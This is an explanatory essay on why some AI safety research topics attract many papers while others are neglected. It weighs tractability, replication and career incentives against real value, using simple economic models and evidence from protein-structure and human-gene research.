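# Crowded topics in AI safety research: telling career incentives from real value

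## Why can't the number of papers show whether a crowded field is worthwhile?

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The harm might come from a model that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, or from people who misuse a model that works as designed. Most of the research is technical. Researchers train models to behave well, attack them to find where the training fails, study what goes on inside them, and build monitors that run alongside them. A smaller group works on policy, or on the theory of what goals and agents are.

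Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could cause a catastrophe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned that worry into an engineering agenda of five problems. These included reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system on work that people cannot easily check.

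The agenda has since split into dozens of topics. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey by the group Arb Research, sorts about 800 links under them. Its longest list of 2025 outputs, with 57 entries, is for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to see how it misbehaves. Sparse coding comes next with 44. Most people who work on it train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features that a person may be able to interpret. Agent foundations, the mathematics and philosophy of what an agent is and what it means for one to have goals, has 10. The compilers admit that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which somebody can already write a paper. The survey's selection therefore already favours publishable work.

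Most people who write these papers appear only once in the conference record. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. The papers had 20,690 authors, of whom only 4,564 (22%) had two or more papers in the set. Some of the others will have written more elsewhere, since the set leaves out preprints and two of the largest conferences of 2025. A person who appears once might be a doctoral student starting a career, a specialist from another field who helped with one paper, or someone who saw an easy paper to write and moved on.

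### How crowded the field has become

Crowding means a concentration of researchers and papers on one topic. The word does not imply that the concentration is bad.

The most detailed count is *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), in which Silva and Serena Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A quick first pass assigned each paper to a class, and a slower second pass removed those that treated safety as a side note. This left 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The conferences nearly tripled in size over those years, which accounts for part of the 38-fold rise in safety papers, but the share still grew about thirteenfold. Most of the growth came after 2023, with the count rising from 160 that year to 580 in 2024.

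The mix of topics changed as well. The paper numbers below follow from the shares that Silva reports.

| Group of topics | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (understanding how models work inside) | 56% (19 papers) | 33% (about 417) |
| Attacks, defences, training and threats | 18% (6) | 60% (about 770) |
| Agent foundations | 18% (6) | 1% (about 8) |

The 2020 column is based on 34 papers, and Silva warns that shares are unstable in any year with fewer than 50. The percentages also make the declines look worse than the paper counts in brackets do. Interpretability's share fell even though its number of papers grew more than twentyfold. The number of agent foundations papers did not fall, but the rest of the field grew. Silva may also undercount agent foundations by leaving out workshops, preprints and blog posts. The group that rose to 60% is broad. It includes alignment training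 (the methods developers use to make a model follow human wishes), red-teaming and safeguards.

Silva is mainly interested in what the field leaves out, above all harm to Black communities, and deliberately defines safety narrowly, as work on highly capable systems and on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk. A wider definition produces a higher count. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the proceedings of leading AI conferences for keywords and in May 2026 reported more than 2,000 safety papers for 2025, about 12% of the total. Their topics include hate speech, discrimination and factual error, much of which Silva assigns to other classes. The definition also affects the trend. Chalkidis and Søgaard find about 600 safety papers in 2022, already 9% of the total, so on their definition the share grew by only a third in three years. Silva counts 126 papers for 2021 and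 2022 combined.

Nobody has settled which papers count as AI safety research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, an old concern of ordinary engineering. When Silva re-screened 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, only 27% were classified as safety again. There is less doubt that the field is growing. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) found that safety and robustness had the steepest growth of any area it tracked between 2020 and 2025.

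### Three explanations for a crowd

Why do so many people write about jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse) or sparse autoencoders, and so few about agent foundations?

One answer is tractability, meaning how much progress a given amount of work produces on a problem. Researchers who want to be useful should go where effort produces results, and some safety problems are more tractable than others. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) point out in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that deception, flattery of the user and compliance with jailbreaks have public benchmarks, which are standard tests that score a model's behaviour. Scalable oversight has nothing comparable, because the difficulty there is that people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. A researcher with a benchmark can try an idea, see whether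 the score changes, and try another.

Many papers on one topic can also be useful for replication and training. A surprising result from one laboratory may be a fluke, or may hold only for the model it was tested on, and the fifth paper on a method can be the one that shows where it fails. A well-studied topic with public code and a known answer also makes a good first project for a student. The skills learned may later go into harder work, so a dull paper can be worth writing even if nobody ever uses its result.

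The least flattering explanation is publishability, meaning how easily work becomes an accepted paper, whatever its use. Researchers need papers to get degrees, jobs and grants, and some topics yield papers with less risk than others. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complains that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition", but this is one researcher's impression, and Braun gives no data. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest something similar, mentioning low-hanging fruit and "publish or perish" among the reasons research clusters on a few kinds of harm. They say their list of causes reflects their own perception.

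These accounts can all be true of the same topic, even of the same paper, though people usually argue as if only one could be. For example, a public benchmark for jailbreaks lets researchers measure progress, which makes the problem more tractable. It also lets a second group check the first group's defence under the same conditions, gives a student a project with a clear finish, and fills the results table of a paper that reviewers will find easy to judge. Chalkidis and Søgaard connect two of the causes when they write that some threats are easier to detect and fix, which draws work to areas where people expect progress, and that this suits researchers who need publications.

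The mixture can also change over the life of a topic. Early papers may address a solvable problem, later ones may check and teach that work, and the latest may exist mainly because the format is familiar. Chalkidis and Søgaard also propose that companies work on what regulators require and that universities follow the companies. A year-end total counts all of these papers together.

### Average value and marginal value

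People disagree partly because they are unclear about which kind of value they mean. A topic's total value is everything its papers have added to making AI safe. Its average value is that total divided by the number of papers, and its marginal value is what one more paper would add.

For most decisions, only the marginal value matters, meaning the value of the next paper. A student choosing a thesis topic, or a funder with one grant left, can only add to the existing papers on interpretability, whatever their average value. If the early papers found most of what there was to find, the average stays high long after the next paper has become nearly worthless. Conversely, a topic may have a low average because its first fifty papers built tools and cleared up confusions, while the fifty-first is worth a great deal because it can use those tools.

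Besides computing time and salaries, the next paper takes up researchers' time that could have gone to other work. In a reply to Braun, a commenter who posts as Buck argues that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's internal computation, was probably bad for AI safety overall because of what the people who worked on it could have done instead. Someone can hold this view and still accept that interpretability has produced real knowledge, since the comparison is with what the same people might have achieved elsewhere. Someone else might reject the view but agree that the latest papers add little. A paper count doesn't help settle whether the researchers' time was better spent on interpretability than on other work, or how much the latest papers add.

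### A model of entry

A small piece of economics shows why. Let p(n) be the private reward of the nth paper on a topic: what it brings its authors in jobs, grants, reputation and satisfaction. The reward falls as n rises, because authors pick the easy novelties first and reviewers grow harder to impress. Let c be the cost of a paper, including whatever its authors gave up to write it. While p(n) is greater than c, somebody gains by writing the next paper. Once p(n) has fallen to c, nobody does. The topic therefore grows until

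p(n) = c

and stops there. Value to safety appears nowhere in this condition. It can affect the number of papers only through p, that is, only so far as employers, funders, reviewers and the authors' own consciences reward it.

In two imaginary topics, one steady and one fading, each paper takes 2 units of effort and the nth paper brings its authors 10 − 0.08n units of benefit. The first paper brings 9.92, the fiftieth brings 6 and the hundredth brings exactly 2. The 101st would bring 1.92, less than the effort it takes, so nobody writes it and each topic ends up with 100 papers.

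In the steady topic, every paper adds exactly as much to safety as it brings its authors. In the fading topic, the nth paper adds 10 × 0.9ⁿ units, so the first adds 9, the tenth about 3.5 and the fiftieth about 0.05.

| | Steady topic | Fading topic |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 100 | 100 |
| Cost per paper | 2 | 2 |
| Private reward, all papers | 596 | 596 |
| Private reward, last paper | 2 | 2 |
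| Value to safety, all papers | 596 | about 90 |
| Value to safety, average paper | about 6 | 0.9 |
| Value to safety, last paper | 2 | about 0.0003 |

Each crowd spent 200 units. The steady topic returned almost three times that, and the fading topic returned less than half. Only the first fifteen papers on the fading topic were worth what was spent on them. They yielded about 71 of the topic's 90 units, while the remaining 85 papers used 170 units and added fewer than 19.

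An observer who knows only the first four rows cannot tell these topics apart. This is an identification problem, which means that different causes would produce the same data, so the data alone cannot show which one is at work. More data of the same kind would not help, because a perfect count of papers, the exact cost of each and a full record of what every author gained would still fit both columns. In practice, observers have only the count and perhaps a guess at the cost, from which they can infer roughly what the last paper was worth to its authors. Researchers in structural biology and human genetics have faced the same difficulty and found partial ways round it.

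The average value of a topic's papers can be high even when the marginal value of another paper is low. If every paper in the fading topic were worth ten times as much, the topic would yield 900 units, or 9 per paper, well above the steady topic. Its hundredth paper would still add only 0.003 units. Someone who defends the topic by its achievements could therefore be right, and so could someone who would stop funding it tomorrow.

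A low paper count is just as hard to interpret. Suppose the private reward falls ten times faster, as 10 − 0.8n, while the value to safety stays the same as in the steady topic. Researchers stop entering at ten papers, although the tenth adds 9.2 units of value at a cost of 2. Agent foundations, with about eight papers in 2025, could be such a topic, where good work goes undone because the private reward is too small. It could equally be a topic with little to find.

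Real research does not settle into such a neat balance. Funders steer people, researchers follow friends and supervisors, and a topic may keep growing for a year or two after it has stopped helping careers. Authors also differ in how much effort a paper takes them. These complications make the number of papers a worse guide to private reward without making it a guide to value. If reviewers and employers rewarded each paper by its use to safety, every crowded topic would look like the steady topic, and counting papers would be a reasonable way to judge value. The dispute is therefore about how closely scientific credit follows value.

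### Why credit and value come apart

Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, answer part of that question with a model in which scientists may leave their ordinary work to join a race for one famous problem. Each scientist has some amount of scientific capital, h, which covers ability, money and staff. The first to solve the problem takes a prize V and the others get nothing. Entry costs a fixed sum F, plus x per unit of capital for as long as the race lasts. If the problem has difficulty d and the entrants have H units of capital between them, the expected wait for a solution is d/H, and a scientist wins with probability h/H. The expected payoff from joining is then

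(V − xd) × h/H − F.

Their example has three scholars trying to decode a prehistoric inscription. Alice has capital of 10, Bob has 5 and Carol has 4. The prize is 20, the difficulty 5, the running cost 1 and the fixed cost 4. Alice alone would expect to gain 11. If Bob joins her, she would expect to gain 6 and he would expect to gain 1. Carol would expect to lose 0.84 if she joined them, so she stays out.

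Not counting his fixed cost, Bob gains 5 by entering and Alice loses 5, so his entry mostly moves the prize from one person to another. Society gets the solution sooner, with the expected wait falling from half a unit of time to a third. Whether that justifies a second fixed cost depends on how much society benefits from the solution and how heavily it discounts the future, but Bob considers neither when deciding whether to enter.

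We can quantify this with the paper's welfare formula. Suppose society discounts at a rate of 0.1 and bears the same costs as the scholars. If the solution is worth 20 to society, the same as the prize, Bob's entry adds about 0.2 units at a cost of 4, so one entrant would have been better than two. If the solution is worth 1,000, Carol's entry would add about 6.6 units at a cost of 4, but she still doesn't enter because the prize has not changed. Two people enter in both cases, which is too many in the first and too few in the second. Bergstrom and colleagues prove more generally that both errors are possible. They also allow for scientists who win prestige on problems of little use to society, and for important problems that academics undervalue.

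A race with a single winner fits AI safety poorly, because most papers report a step and few claim to solve a whole problem. An extension of the model fits better. It divides the problem into stages and gives credit to whoever publishes each stage first. In one example, two scientists compete for a reward of 60 for the first stage and 30 for the second, though the stages are equally difficult and society benefits only once both are complete. If the second stage has a fixed cost of 5, both scientists continue to the end. If the cost is 6, the weaker one publishes on the first stage and leaves. Bergstrom and colleagues argue that open publication can in this way leave too few people working on hard stages. For the same reason, a field that gives credit for every step may crowd its early steps.

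The model fits less well on who joins a topic. It predicts that only the scientists with the most capital will enter, but most authors in Roytburg and Miller's data appear only once. The most likely fix is to assume that the fixed cost, F, is low. The payoff then stays positive for people with little capital, and almost anyone can join. Topics with public code, models and benchmarks have a low fixed cost.

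Credit can shape a field even when nobody calculates as Bob and Carol do. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated a hundred laboratories that test hypotheses, one in ten of them true. Journals in the simulation accept every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. Laboratories that take more care work more slowly and make fewer false claims. At each step an old laboratory closes, and a successful one founds a successor that inherits its habits with small random changes. Nobody cheats or plans, but care still declines towards its minimum because careless laboratories publish more and so leave more successors.

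In the model, the number of papers can grow much faster than the number of true findings. If a laboratory's chance of detecting a true effect stays at 80%, it produces about 0.08 publishable new results per time step at the initial level of care, of which 0.05 are true. At the lowest level of care, it produces 0.68, of which 0.08 are true. Papers increase almost ninefold, while true findings rise by 60%. Nearly all of the additional results are false, so a count of papers would greatly overstate the growth in knowledge.

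Replication slowed the decline in the simulation but did not stop it, even when half of all studies were replications and the original laboratory's penalty for a failed replication was a hundred times the reward for a new result. Some careless laboratories avoided the penalty by luck, and they had the best records.

The simulation shows that this could happen, and the evidence that it has happened comes from the social and behavioural sciences. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, in those fields between 1960 and 2011. Average power for small effects was 0.24, with no upward trend despite decades of advice to improve it. Experiments on AI models are cheaper to repeat than experiments on people, and researchers often share their code, so bad results may come to light sooner. Smaldino and McElreath also point out that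 hiring committees care about the quality and importance of work as well as its volume, and that the decline need not occur where they do.

Smaldino and McElreath's model is about methods, so applying it to topics is an inference, though a small one. They themselves warn that researchers who want to pursue complex questions may end up without jobs if shallower work produces more papers. Supervisors pass on topics as well as habits, and groups that publish more place more students in jobs. Easy topics can therefore spread even if no student chooses one cynically, as long as the students who happen to like them get the posts.

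### What each explanation predicts

Theory gives reasons to expect a gap between credit and value, but theory alone cannot establish how large the gap is in interpretability or red-teaming. That requires observations that would differ between the steady topic and the fading one. One such observation is whether researchers who depend less on publication choose the same topics as those who need papers. Citations show whether later work builds on a result. A fair re-test compares a method with a baseline, a simple existing method given the same care and data. Uptake, the use of a result by someone who has to make something work, is clearest in deployed safeguards, the protective measures that run on AI systems open to the public. A change in how hard papers are to produce or how much credit they bring can also separate the explanations, because a crowd that came for easy papers should move when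 they stop being easy.

The predictions below are tendencies. A topic that owes its crowd to all three causes will show some of each.

| Kind of evidence | If the problem is tractable | If the crowd replicates and trains | If the papers are easy to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with different incentives | Those who do not need papers choose the topic too | Mostly newcomers choose it, and they later move on | Interest drops where papers do not count towards a career |
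| Citations and reuse | Later work, including work on other topics, builds on the methods | Few citations to each paper, but corrections change what others believe | Citations come mostly from similar papers, as background |
| Fair re-tests | New methods beat simple baselines | Re-tests are common and correct earlier claims | Reported gains shrink or vanish |
| Use by AI companies | Methods reach deployed safeguards | Companies hire the people more than they adopt the methods | Little uptake of either kind |
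| Changes in cost, reward or evidence | People leave when they solve the problem or learn that an approach fails | Checks cluster after surprising results, then taper off | Numbers follow the ease of publishing, even after bad news about the methods |

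## How have other sciences separated career incentives from real value?

Some of the most careful attempts come from biology, where public databases record what researchers study and, in one field, the quality of their work. Economists have used these records to compare scientists who need publications with scientists who don't. Other researchers have compared the attention each human gene receives with evidence of its importance that doesn't depend on paper counts.

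### Races to solve protein structures

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biology, the field that works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A team grows crystals of a protein, passes X-rays through them, and fits a model of the protein's atoms to the resulting X-ray pattern. Journals require teams to deposit the result in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, before they publish, so the archive holds nearly every solved structure, with dates.

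The study begins with a model of one scientist's decision. A project has potential P, which is what a perfect solution would be worth in professional credit. The scientist chooses how long to work on it, m. Quality, Q(m), rises with time, but more and more slowly. The first team to finish receives a share s₁ of the credit and the second a smaller share s₂. If the scientist wins with probability π and discounts the future at rate r, the expected reward is

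e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πs₁ + (1 − π)s₂].

P multiplies everything else in this expression, so it has no direct effect on the best choice of m. A scientist with no rivals would spend as long on an obscure protein as on a famous one. With rivals, every extra month of work lowers π, and a famous protein attracts more rivals because scientists invest more in starting projects with a high P. The model therefore predicts that scientists will rush most on the projects with the highest P, and that the quality of those projects will suffer.

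To test this, Hill and Stein needed to know how promising each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They used more than 4,000 facts available in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how the eventual paper would rank for citations in its first three years. The predictions explain only about 18% of the variation in actual rank, but they are useful because they don't depend on how well a particular team did its work.

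The study counts two teams as racing if the loser had already deposited its structure when the winner's became public. This definition misses rivals who gave up earlier, but the archive's dates make it easy to apply. To judge quality, the study combines three measures that the archive's own software calculates for every structure: how much detail the X-ray data show, how well the model fits data that the team set aside, and how many of its bond angles are physically unlikely. Authors cannot inflate these scores by writing a persuasive paper. Few fields have similar measures, and Hill and Stein say it is hard to imagine an objective ranking of papers in economics or mathematics.

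Hill and Stein's main sample has 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein. They compare proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th, using only the 16,215 structures that university and company laboratories solved. The high-potential structures were about 60% more likely to be in a race (roughly 10% against 6%). Teams finished them more than two months faster, and the structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality.

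### Hard projects or hasty work?

Hill and Stein tested whether the structures of famous proteins are worse because those proteins are harder to solve, rather than because scientists hurry. They first adjusted for the size of each protein, since large proteins are harder to crystallise and model. Size strongly predicted quality, but adjusting for it reduced the effect of potential by only about a tenth. The pattern also held, somewhat more weakly, when they compared structures by the same lead scientist, so it isn't just that careless people choose famous proteins.

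A protein's size doesn't capture every kind of difficulty, so the study also examines structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission was to solve a wide variety of proteins and so make later structures easier to find. About 20% of their structures were ever published in a journal, compared with more than 80% for other laboratories. These scientists used the same methods and deposited their structures in the same archive, but had much less reason to care about being first.

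The two groups can be compared by how each one's work changes as potential rises. Comparing their average quality would prove little, because the structural genomics groups tended to choose smaller, simpler and less famous proteins. They also deposited their results about a year sooner on average, partly because they often had no paper to write. The figures below follow from Hill and Stein's regression estimates.

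| Change from a low-potential to a high-potential protein | Universities and companies | Structural genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | about 2.5 months less | almost 2 months more | over 4 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | −0.65 | −0.26 | −0.39 |

Suppose that high-potential proteins are harder, and that the extra difficulty lowers quality by 0.26 standard deviations whoever does the work. That would explain the whole decline among the structural genomics groups and 0.26 of the decline among the other laboratories, but not the remaining 0.39. Subtracting one slope from the other removes whatever the two groups share, including kinds of difficulty that nobody has measured, and leaves the part associated with caring about priority.

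The subtraction works only if difficulty rises with potential at the same rate in both groups. It would fail if, for example, the structural genomics groups had picked the easy proteins among the famous ones. Adjusting for size barely changes the difference, which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out. The subtraction could instead remove too much, because if the structural genomics groups cared a little about priority, some of their decline came from haste. Hill and Stein lean towards this second possibility and treat 0.4 as a likely lower bound.

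They also ran an experiment, since archive records can't show what scientists were thinking. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results, and 309 completed the survey. Half read that the project would suit a top journal, and half that it would suit a middling one. On average, the first group put the chance of a rival team at 72% and the second at 57%. In a separate question, scientists who were almost certain they had a rival expected to submit in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those almost certain they had none. The scientists with a rival also planned slightly fewer checks. The drop was 3.4% overall and 5 to 10% for repeating key experiments and running additional ones.

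A larger version of the survey drew 8,237 responses from other sciences, including ecology, optics and social psychology. Scientists in every field expected to work faster when they had a rival, and in nearly every field they planned fewer checks. In structural biology, a project's potential had an unusually large effect on how many rivals people expected. Nearly 100,000 scientists received the survey, so most did not answer, and those who did reported only what they intended to do. The survey did not cover any computing fields.

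### What hasty work can and cannot show

Later teams solved many of the poor structures again, and the best available version of each protein recovered, on average, about three quarters of the quality lost to racing. But improving a structure usually means growing new crystals and starting almost from scratch. Hill and Stein count between 19,000 and 55,000 repeats, depending on the definition, and assume each cost $120,000. The total since 1971 is $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion if the cost per structure is varied as well. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

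These totals are rough. The highest attributes every repeat to haste, though some teams will have had other reasons to solve a protein again. The lowest counts only repeats that raised quality substantially, but still assumes that a more careful first team would have made them unnecessary. Neither includes the harm from waiting for the first improvement, which took 3.1 years on average.

In AI safety, finding that many papers on jailbreaks or sparse autoencoders are rushed reveals a problem with the papers, but it doesn't show that either topic is worthless or that a careful paper on it would be. Valuable topics also attract new researchers, and the influx leads to rushed work. Someone who ranked proteins by the quality of the research on them would have put them in almost the reverse order of their value, with the obscure ones on top.

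Haste is not evidence that a topic is valuable either. The study measures potential by forecast citations, which are closer to the private reward for a paper than to its value to medicine, so a protein could score highly because it was fashionable. Hill and Stein do show that quality matters to people outside the field. Structures with a resolution worse than about 2.5 angstroms (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre) are the targets of noticeably fewer drugs, and about 35% of the structures from universities and companies were worse than that. But this is evidence about the use of good work, and it is little help in judging whether the most cited proteins are the ones that medicine most needs.

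The effect also depends on three conditions that AI safety may not meet. Scientists have to agree in advance about which projects are promising, or they won't crowd into the same ones. They have to lose something by coming second. And quality has to come from steady effort, because if it comes from a lucky idea, an extra six months may add nothing. Topics with public benchmarks probably meet the first condition. It is less clear how far the other two hold, particularly for experiments on AI models that take days and are cheap to repeat. Unlike a second crystallographer, who has to grow new crystals, a second AI team can often build on the first team's code.

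Bikard (2018), described in the What's New Under the Sun newsletter post *How bad is publish-or-perish for the quality of science?*, also compared groups with different incentives. Bikard found 39 discoveries that academic and industry scientists had made independently at about the same time, so the papers being compared covered the same subject. Patents were 23% less likely to cite the academic paper than the industry paper on the same discovery. Inventors explained in interviews that a company eventually has to make a drug work, while an academic may only have to get the paper into a good journal. This is evidence of what inventors trust, and they could be mistaken. They might also notice industry papers more because they know the people who wrote them.

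### Attention and importance among human genes

Comparing groups can show that incentives change how people work, but not whether they are working on the right things. Judging that requires a measure of importance that is independent of a topic's popularity. Geneticists have at least the beginnings of such a measure, because modern methods can test nearly every human gene at once without anyone choosing which genes to study.

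Most research on human genes deals with about 2,000 of the roughly 19,000 that carry instructions for proteins. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) examined why some genes are studied more than others. They collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features for each of 12,948 genes, trained a statistical model on 90% of the genes, and used it to predict the number of papers on the rest. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. Fifteen features predicted the number of papers almost as well as all 430. They included the length of the gene, the amount of its product in common tissues, and the electrical charge of its protein.

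Many of these features made a gene easier to study with the methods of the 1980s and 1990s. For instance, a protein that cells make in large amounts is easier to find. Early attention persisted, and the 16% of genes that had appeared in a paper by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. When the model also included how much researchers had written about the related genes in mice, flies and other laboratory organisms, the correlation rose to 0.87.

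Ease of study is a form of tractability, so this alone is no argument against researchers crowding into the same genes. The problem is that they were still choosing genes by what had been tractable decades earlier. Of the genes that had never been the main subject of a paper, 83% already had some data that could guide an experiment, and a quarter had at least three different kinds. Stoeger and colleagues mention several possible reasons for sticking with the older choices, including habit, a lack of ready-made materials, and the risk to a junior scientist's career.

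The study compared the attention genes received with two signs of their importance. The first is that healthy people rarely carry a broken copy of the gene, which suggests that losing it does harm. The second is a link to a disease or trait in genome-wide association studies, which scan the DNA of large numbers of people for such links. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to show one of these signs, but they received 13 times as much attention.

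So the crowd was partly right, since popular genes were more likely to matter. Stoeger and colleagues conclude that the well-studied genes still get a disproportionate share of research, but a proportionate share may not be the right standard. Suppose n papers on a gene of importance w produce knowledge worth w × √n. The value of the next paper is then w/(2√n). A given number of papers does the most good when this marginal value is equal for every gene, which requires n to be proportional to w². A gene 3.6 times as important should then get about 13 times as many papers, and the observed distribution would be about right.

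If knowledge grows with the logarithm of n instead, the next paper is worth w/n, and attention should be proportional to importance. A thirteenfold difference in attention would then be far too large. The comparison depends on how quickly each further paper on a gene adds less knowledge, which Stoeger and colleagues didn't measure. They also recorded only whether a gene showed each sign of importance, not how much the gene matters, so the most popular genes could be more than five times as important as the least popular ones.

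Their results on funding are harder to explain away. The same approach predicted how much money the US National Institutes of Health had spent on research into each gene, with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 features about known links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and using the disease features alone gave 0.43. If the money had followed medical need, the disease features should have predicted it better. However, the 15 main features included how well a gene tolerates mutations, so the model was not predicting attention from convenience alone.

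### Where the neglected genes drop out

Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, looked for the point at which researchers lose interest in a gene. For studies that test very large numbers of genes at once, they compared the genes each study found with those named in its title or abstract.

| Type of study | Studies | Genes found | Genes named in titles or abstracts |
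|---|---|---|---|
| Which genes are more or less active | 148 | 18,295 | 161 (0.9%) |
| What happens when a gene is switched off | 15 | 9,268 | 18 (0.2%) |
| Which proteins stick together | 296 | 7,919 | 311 (3.9%) |
| Genome-wide association | 450 | 1,043 | 413 (39.6%) |

The 148 studies of gene activity found 18,295 genes, which were about as well studied as human genes in general. The authors named 161 of them, and these were much better studied. Later papers that cited these studies named 692 of the 18,295, which were also popular genes. The experiments had found neglected genes, but the authors dropped them between getting the results and writing them up.

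A large gap between 18,295 and 161 is to be expected, because an abstract has room for only a few names, and 161 different genes across 148 studies is about one per study. Being among the 18,295 also means little, since that is nearly every protein-coding gene. But limited space doesn't explain why the genes named were so consistently ones that were already famous. A reviewer suggested, in the reports published with the paper, that authors mention a familiar gene to show that their experiment worked. Richardson and colleagues agreed that this could add to a paper's credibility. They also repeated the analysis with one randomly chosen gene from each abstract, to remove the effect of longer lists, and popular genes still dominated.

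They then tested 45 factors that other researchers had proposed as influences on gene choice, and 33 were associated with that choice in at least one type of study. The best predictors were the number of existing papers on the gene and whether a public catalogue offered a plasmid (a ready-made loop of DNA for use in experiments) for it. A plasmid makes a gene easier to study, much as public code does for a topic in AI safety, but laboratories also make plasmids for the genes they already study.

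If researchers avoid little-studied genes for the sake of their careers, they may be misjudging the reward. Richardson and colleagues found that since 2001, papers on little-studied genes have typically received more citations than papers on popular ones. Another reviewer objected that this needn't mean little-studied genes attract readers, because popular genes might just have accumulated many poor papers that nobody cites. Richardson and colleagues found some support for the objection, since papers on the most popular genes were slightly more likely to be among the least cited. But papers on the least popular genes had at times been three to four times as likely to be among the most cited, so both explanations seem to hold. In genome-wide association and gene activity studies, a gene's popularity made no significant difference to citations, so researchers had little to gain from naming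 a little-studied gene.

### Perhaps popular genes are popular because they matter

In *Human genes*, a commentary on the work of Stoeger and colleagues, Dunham (2018) accepts part of this reading, as the three-to-fivefold difference requires. Richardson and colleagues' data give it some further support. The typical gene found by their genome-wide association studies was already better studied than 75% of all genes, as one would expect if researchers were good at picking out important genes. But longer genes tend to collect more associations in these studies, and length was one of the features that predicted attention, so gene length accounts for part of the agreement.

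The best evidence that researchers' focus on popular genes is not fully justified comes from particular diseases. Richardson and colleagues report that a US government programme had identified promising targets for treating Alzheimer's disease, and that 44% of these genes had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease. Promising targets often disappoint, but it is hard to see how researchers could have judged so many of them unimportant without studying them.

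Even so, the marginal value of more work on a crowded topic only tends to fall, and one new question can reverse the decline. When Dunham was a graduate student in a unit that studied the immune system's complement genes, the function of one of them, C4, seemed well established. Nearly 30 years later, other researchers showed that variation in C4 contributes to schizophrenia, and their work relied on a detailed understanding of the gene's complicated structure.

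### What AI safety could copy

A comparison like Hill and Stein's needs groups that do similar work for different rewards. AI safety roughly has these, because some researchers at AI companies can keep their jobs without publishing. The groups are less closely matched than in structural biology, since company researchers may have models and computing power that students lack. Their employers also have commercial reasons to prefer some topics, whereas structural genomics groups had no product to sell. Companies and universities may favour the same topic because it is valuable, or because they read the same papers and hire from each other.

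Quality can be scored objectively only within some topics. Researchers can test two jailbreak defences against the same attacks, or run two methods for detecting harmful requests on the same data. No score applies to both a defence and a theorem about agents, so nobody can draw Hill and Stein's graph for the whole field. Reviewers' ratings would be a poor substitute, because they are part of the reward that the comparison is supposed to test. They may also penalise new ideas. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites an experiment that randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals, and highly novel proposals received lower scores.

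AI safety's largest gap is that it has no measure of value that doesn't depend on attention. It has no equivalent of a genome scan, which gives a famous gene and an obscure one the same chance of turning up. Nobody can count the catastrophes that a line of research has prevented. We can ask experts which topics matter, but most of them trained in the crowded ones. Use in deployed safeguards depends less on attention, but engineers still have to hear of a method before they can try it, and they mostly work on problems that current systems have. Research on systems that don't exist yet would score close to zero on this measure, even if it turned out to matter most.

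## Do company researchers and surveyed experts favour the topics with the most papers?

Company researchers who don't need to publish are AI safety's nearest equivalent to the structural genomics groups. If they choose the same topics as university researchers, the need for papers is less likely to be the only reason those topics are crowded. Surveys of experts offer a second check, because respondents don't gain a publication by saying that a topic matters.

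### What companies and universities publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a keyword search and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities, and sorted these into eight topics. They split the credit for joint work, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half an OpenAI paper. Counted this way, the companies have 255 safety papers and the universities 438. Safety makes up about 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'.

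Strauss and colleagues chart the eight topics without giving overall percentages for the two groups, but the order among the companies is clear: testing and evaluation first, then alignment, then privacy and security, then interpretability. Policy and the effects of products after release rank low. Company work on agentic safety, which deals with AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, is "notably absent". The researchers report that only universities now address ethics and bias.

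These topics are so broad that a company improving its chatbot can add to its count of safety papers without trying to make anything safer. "Alignment" includes making a system functional and helpful as well as harmless, and "testing" includes measuring what a model can do.

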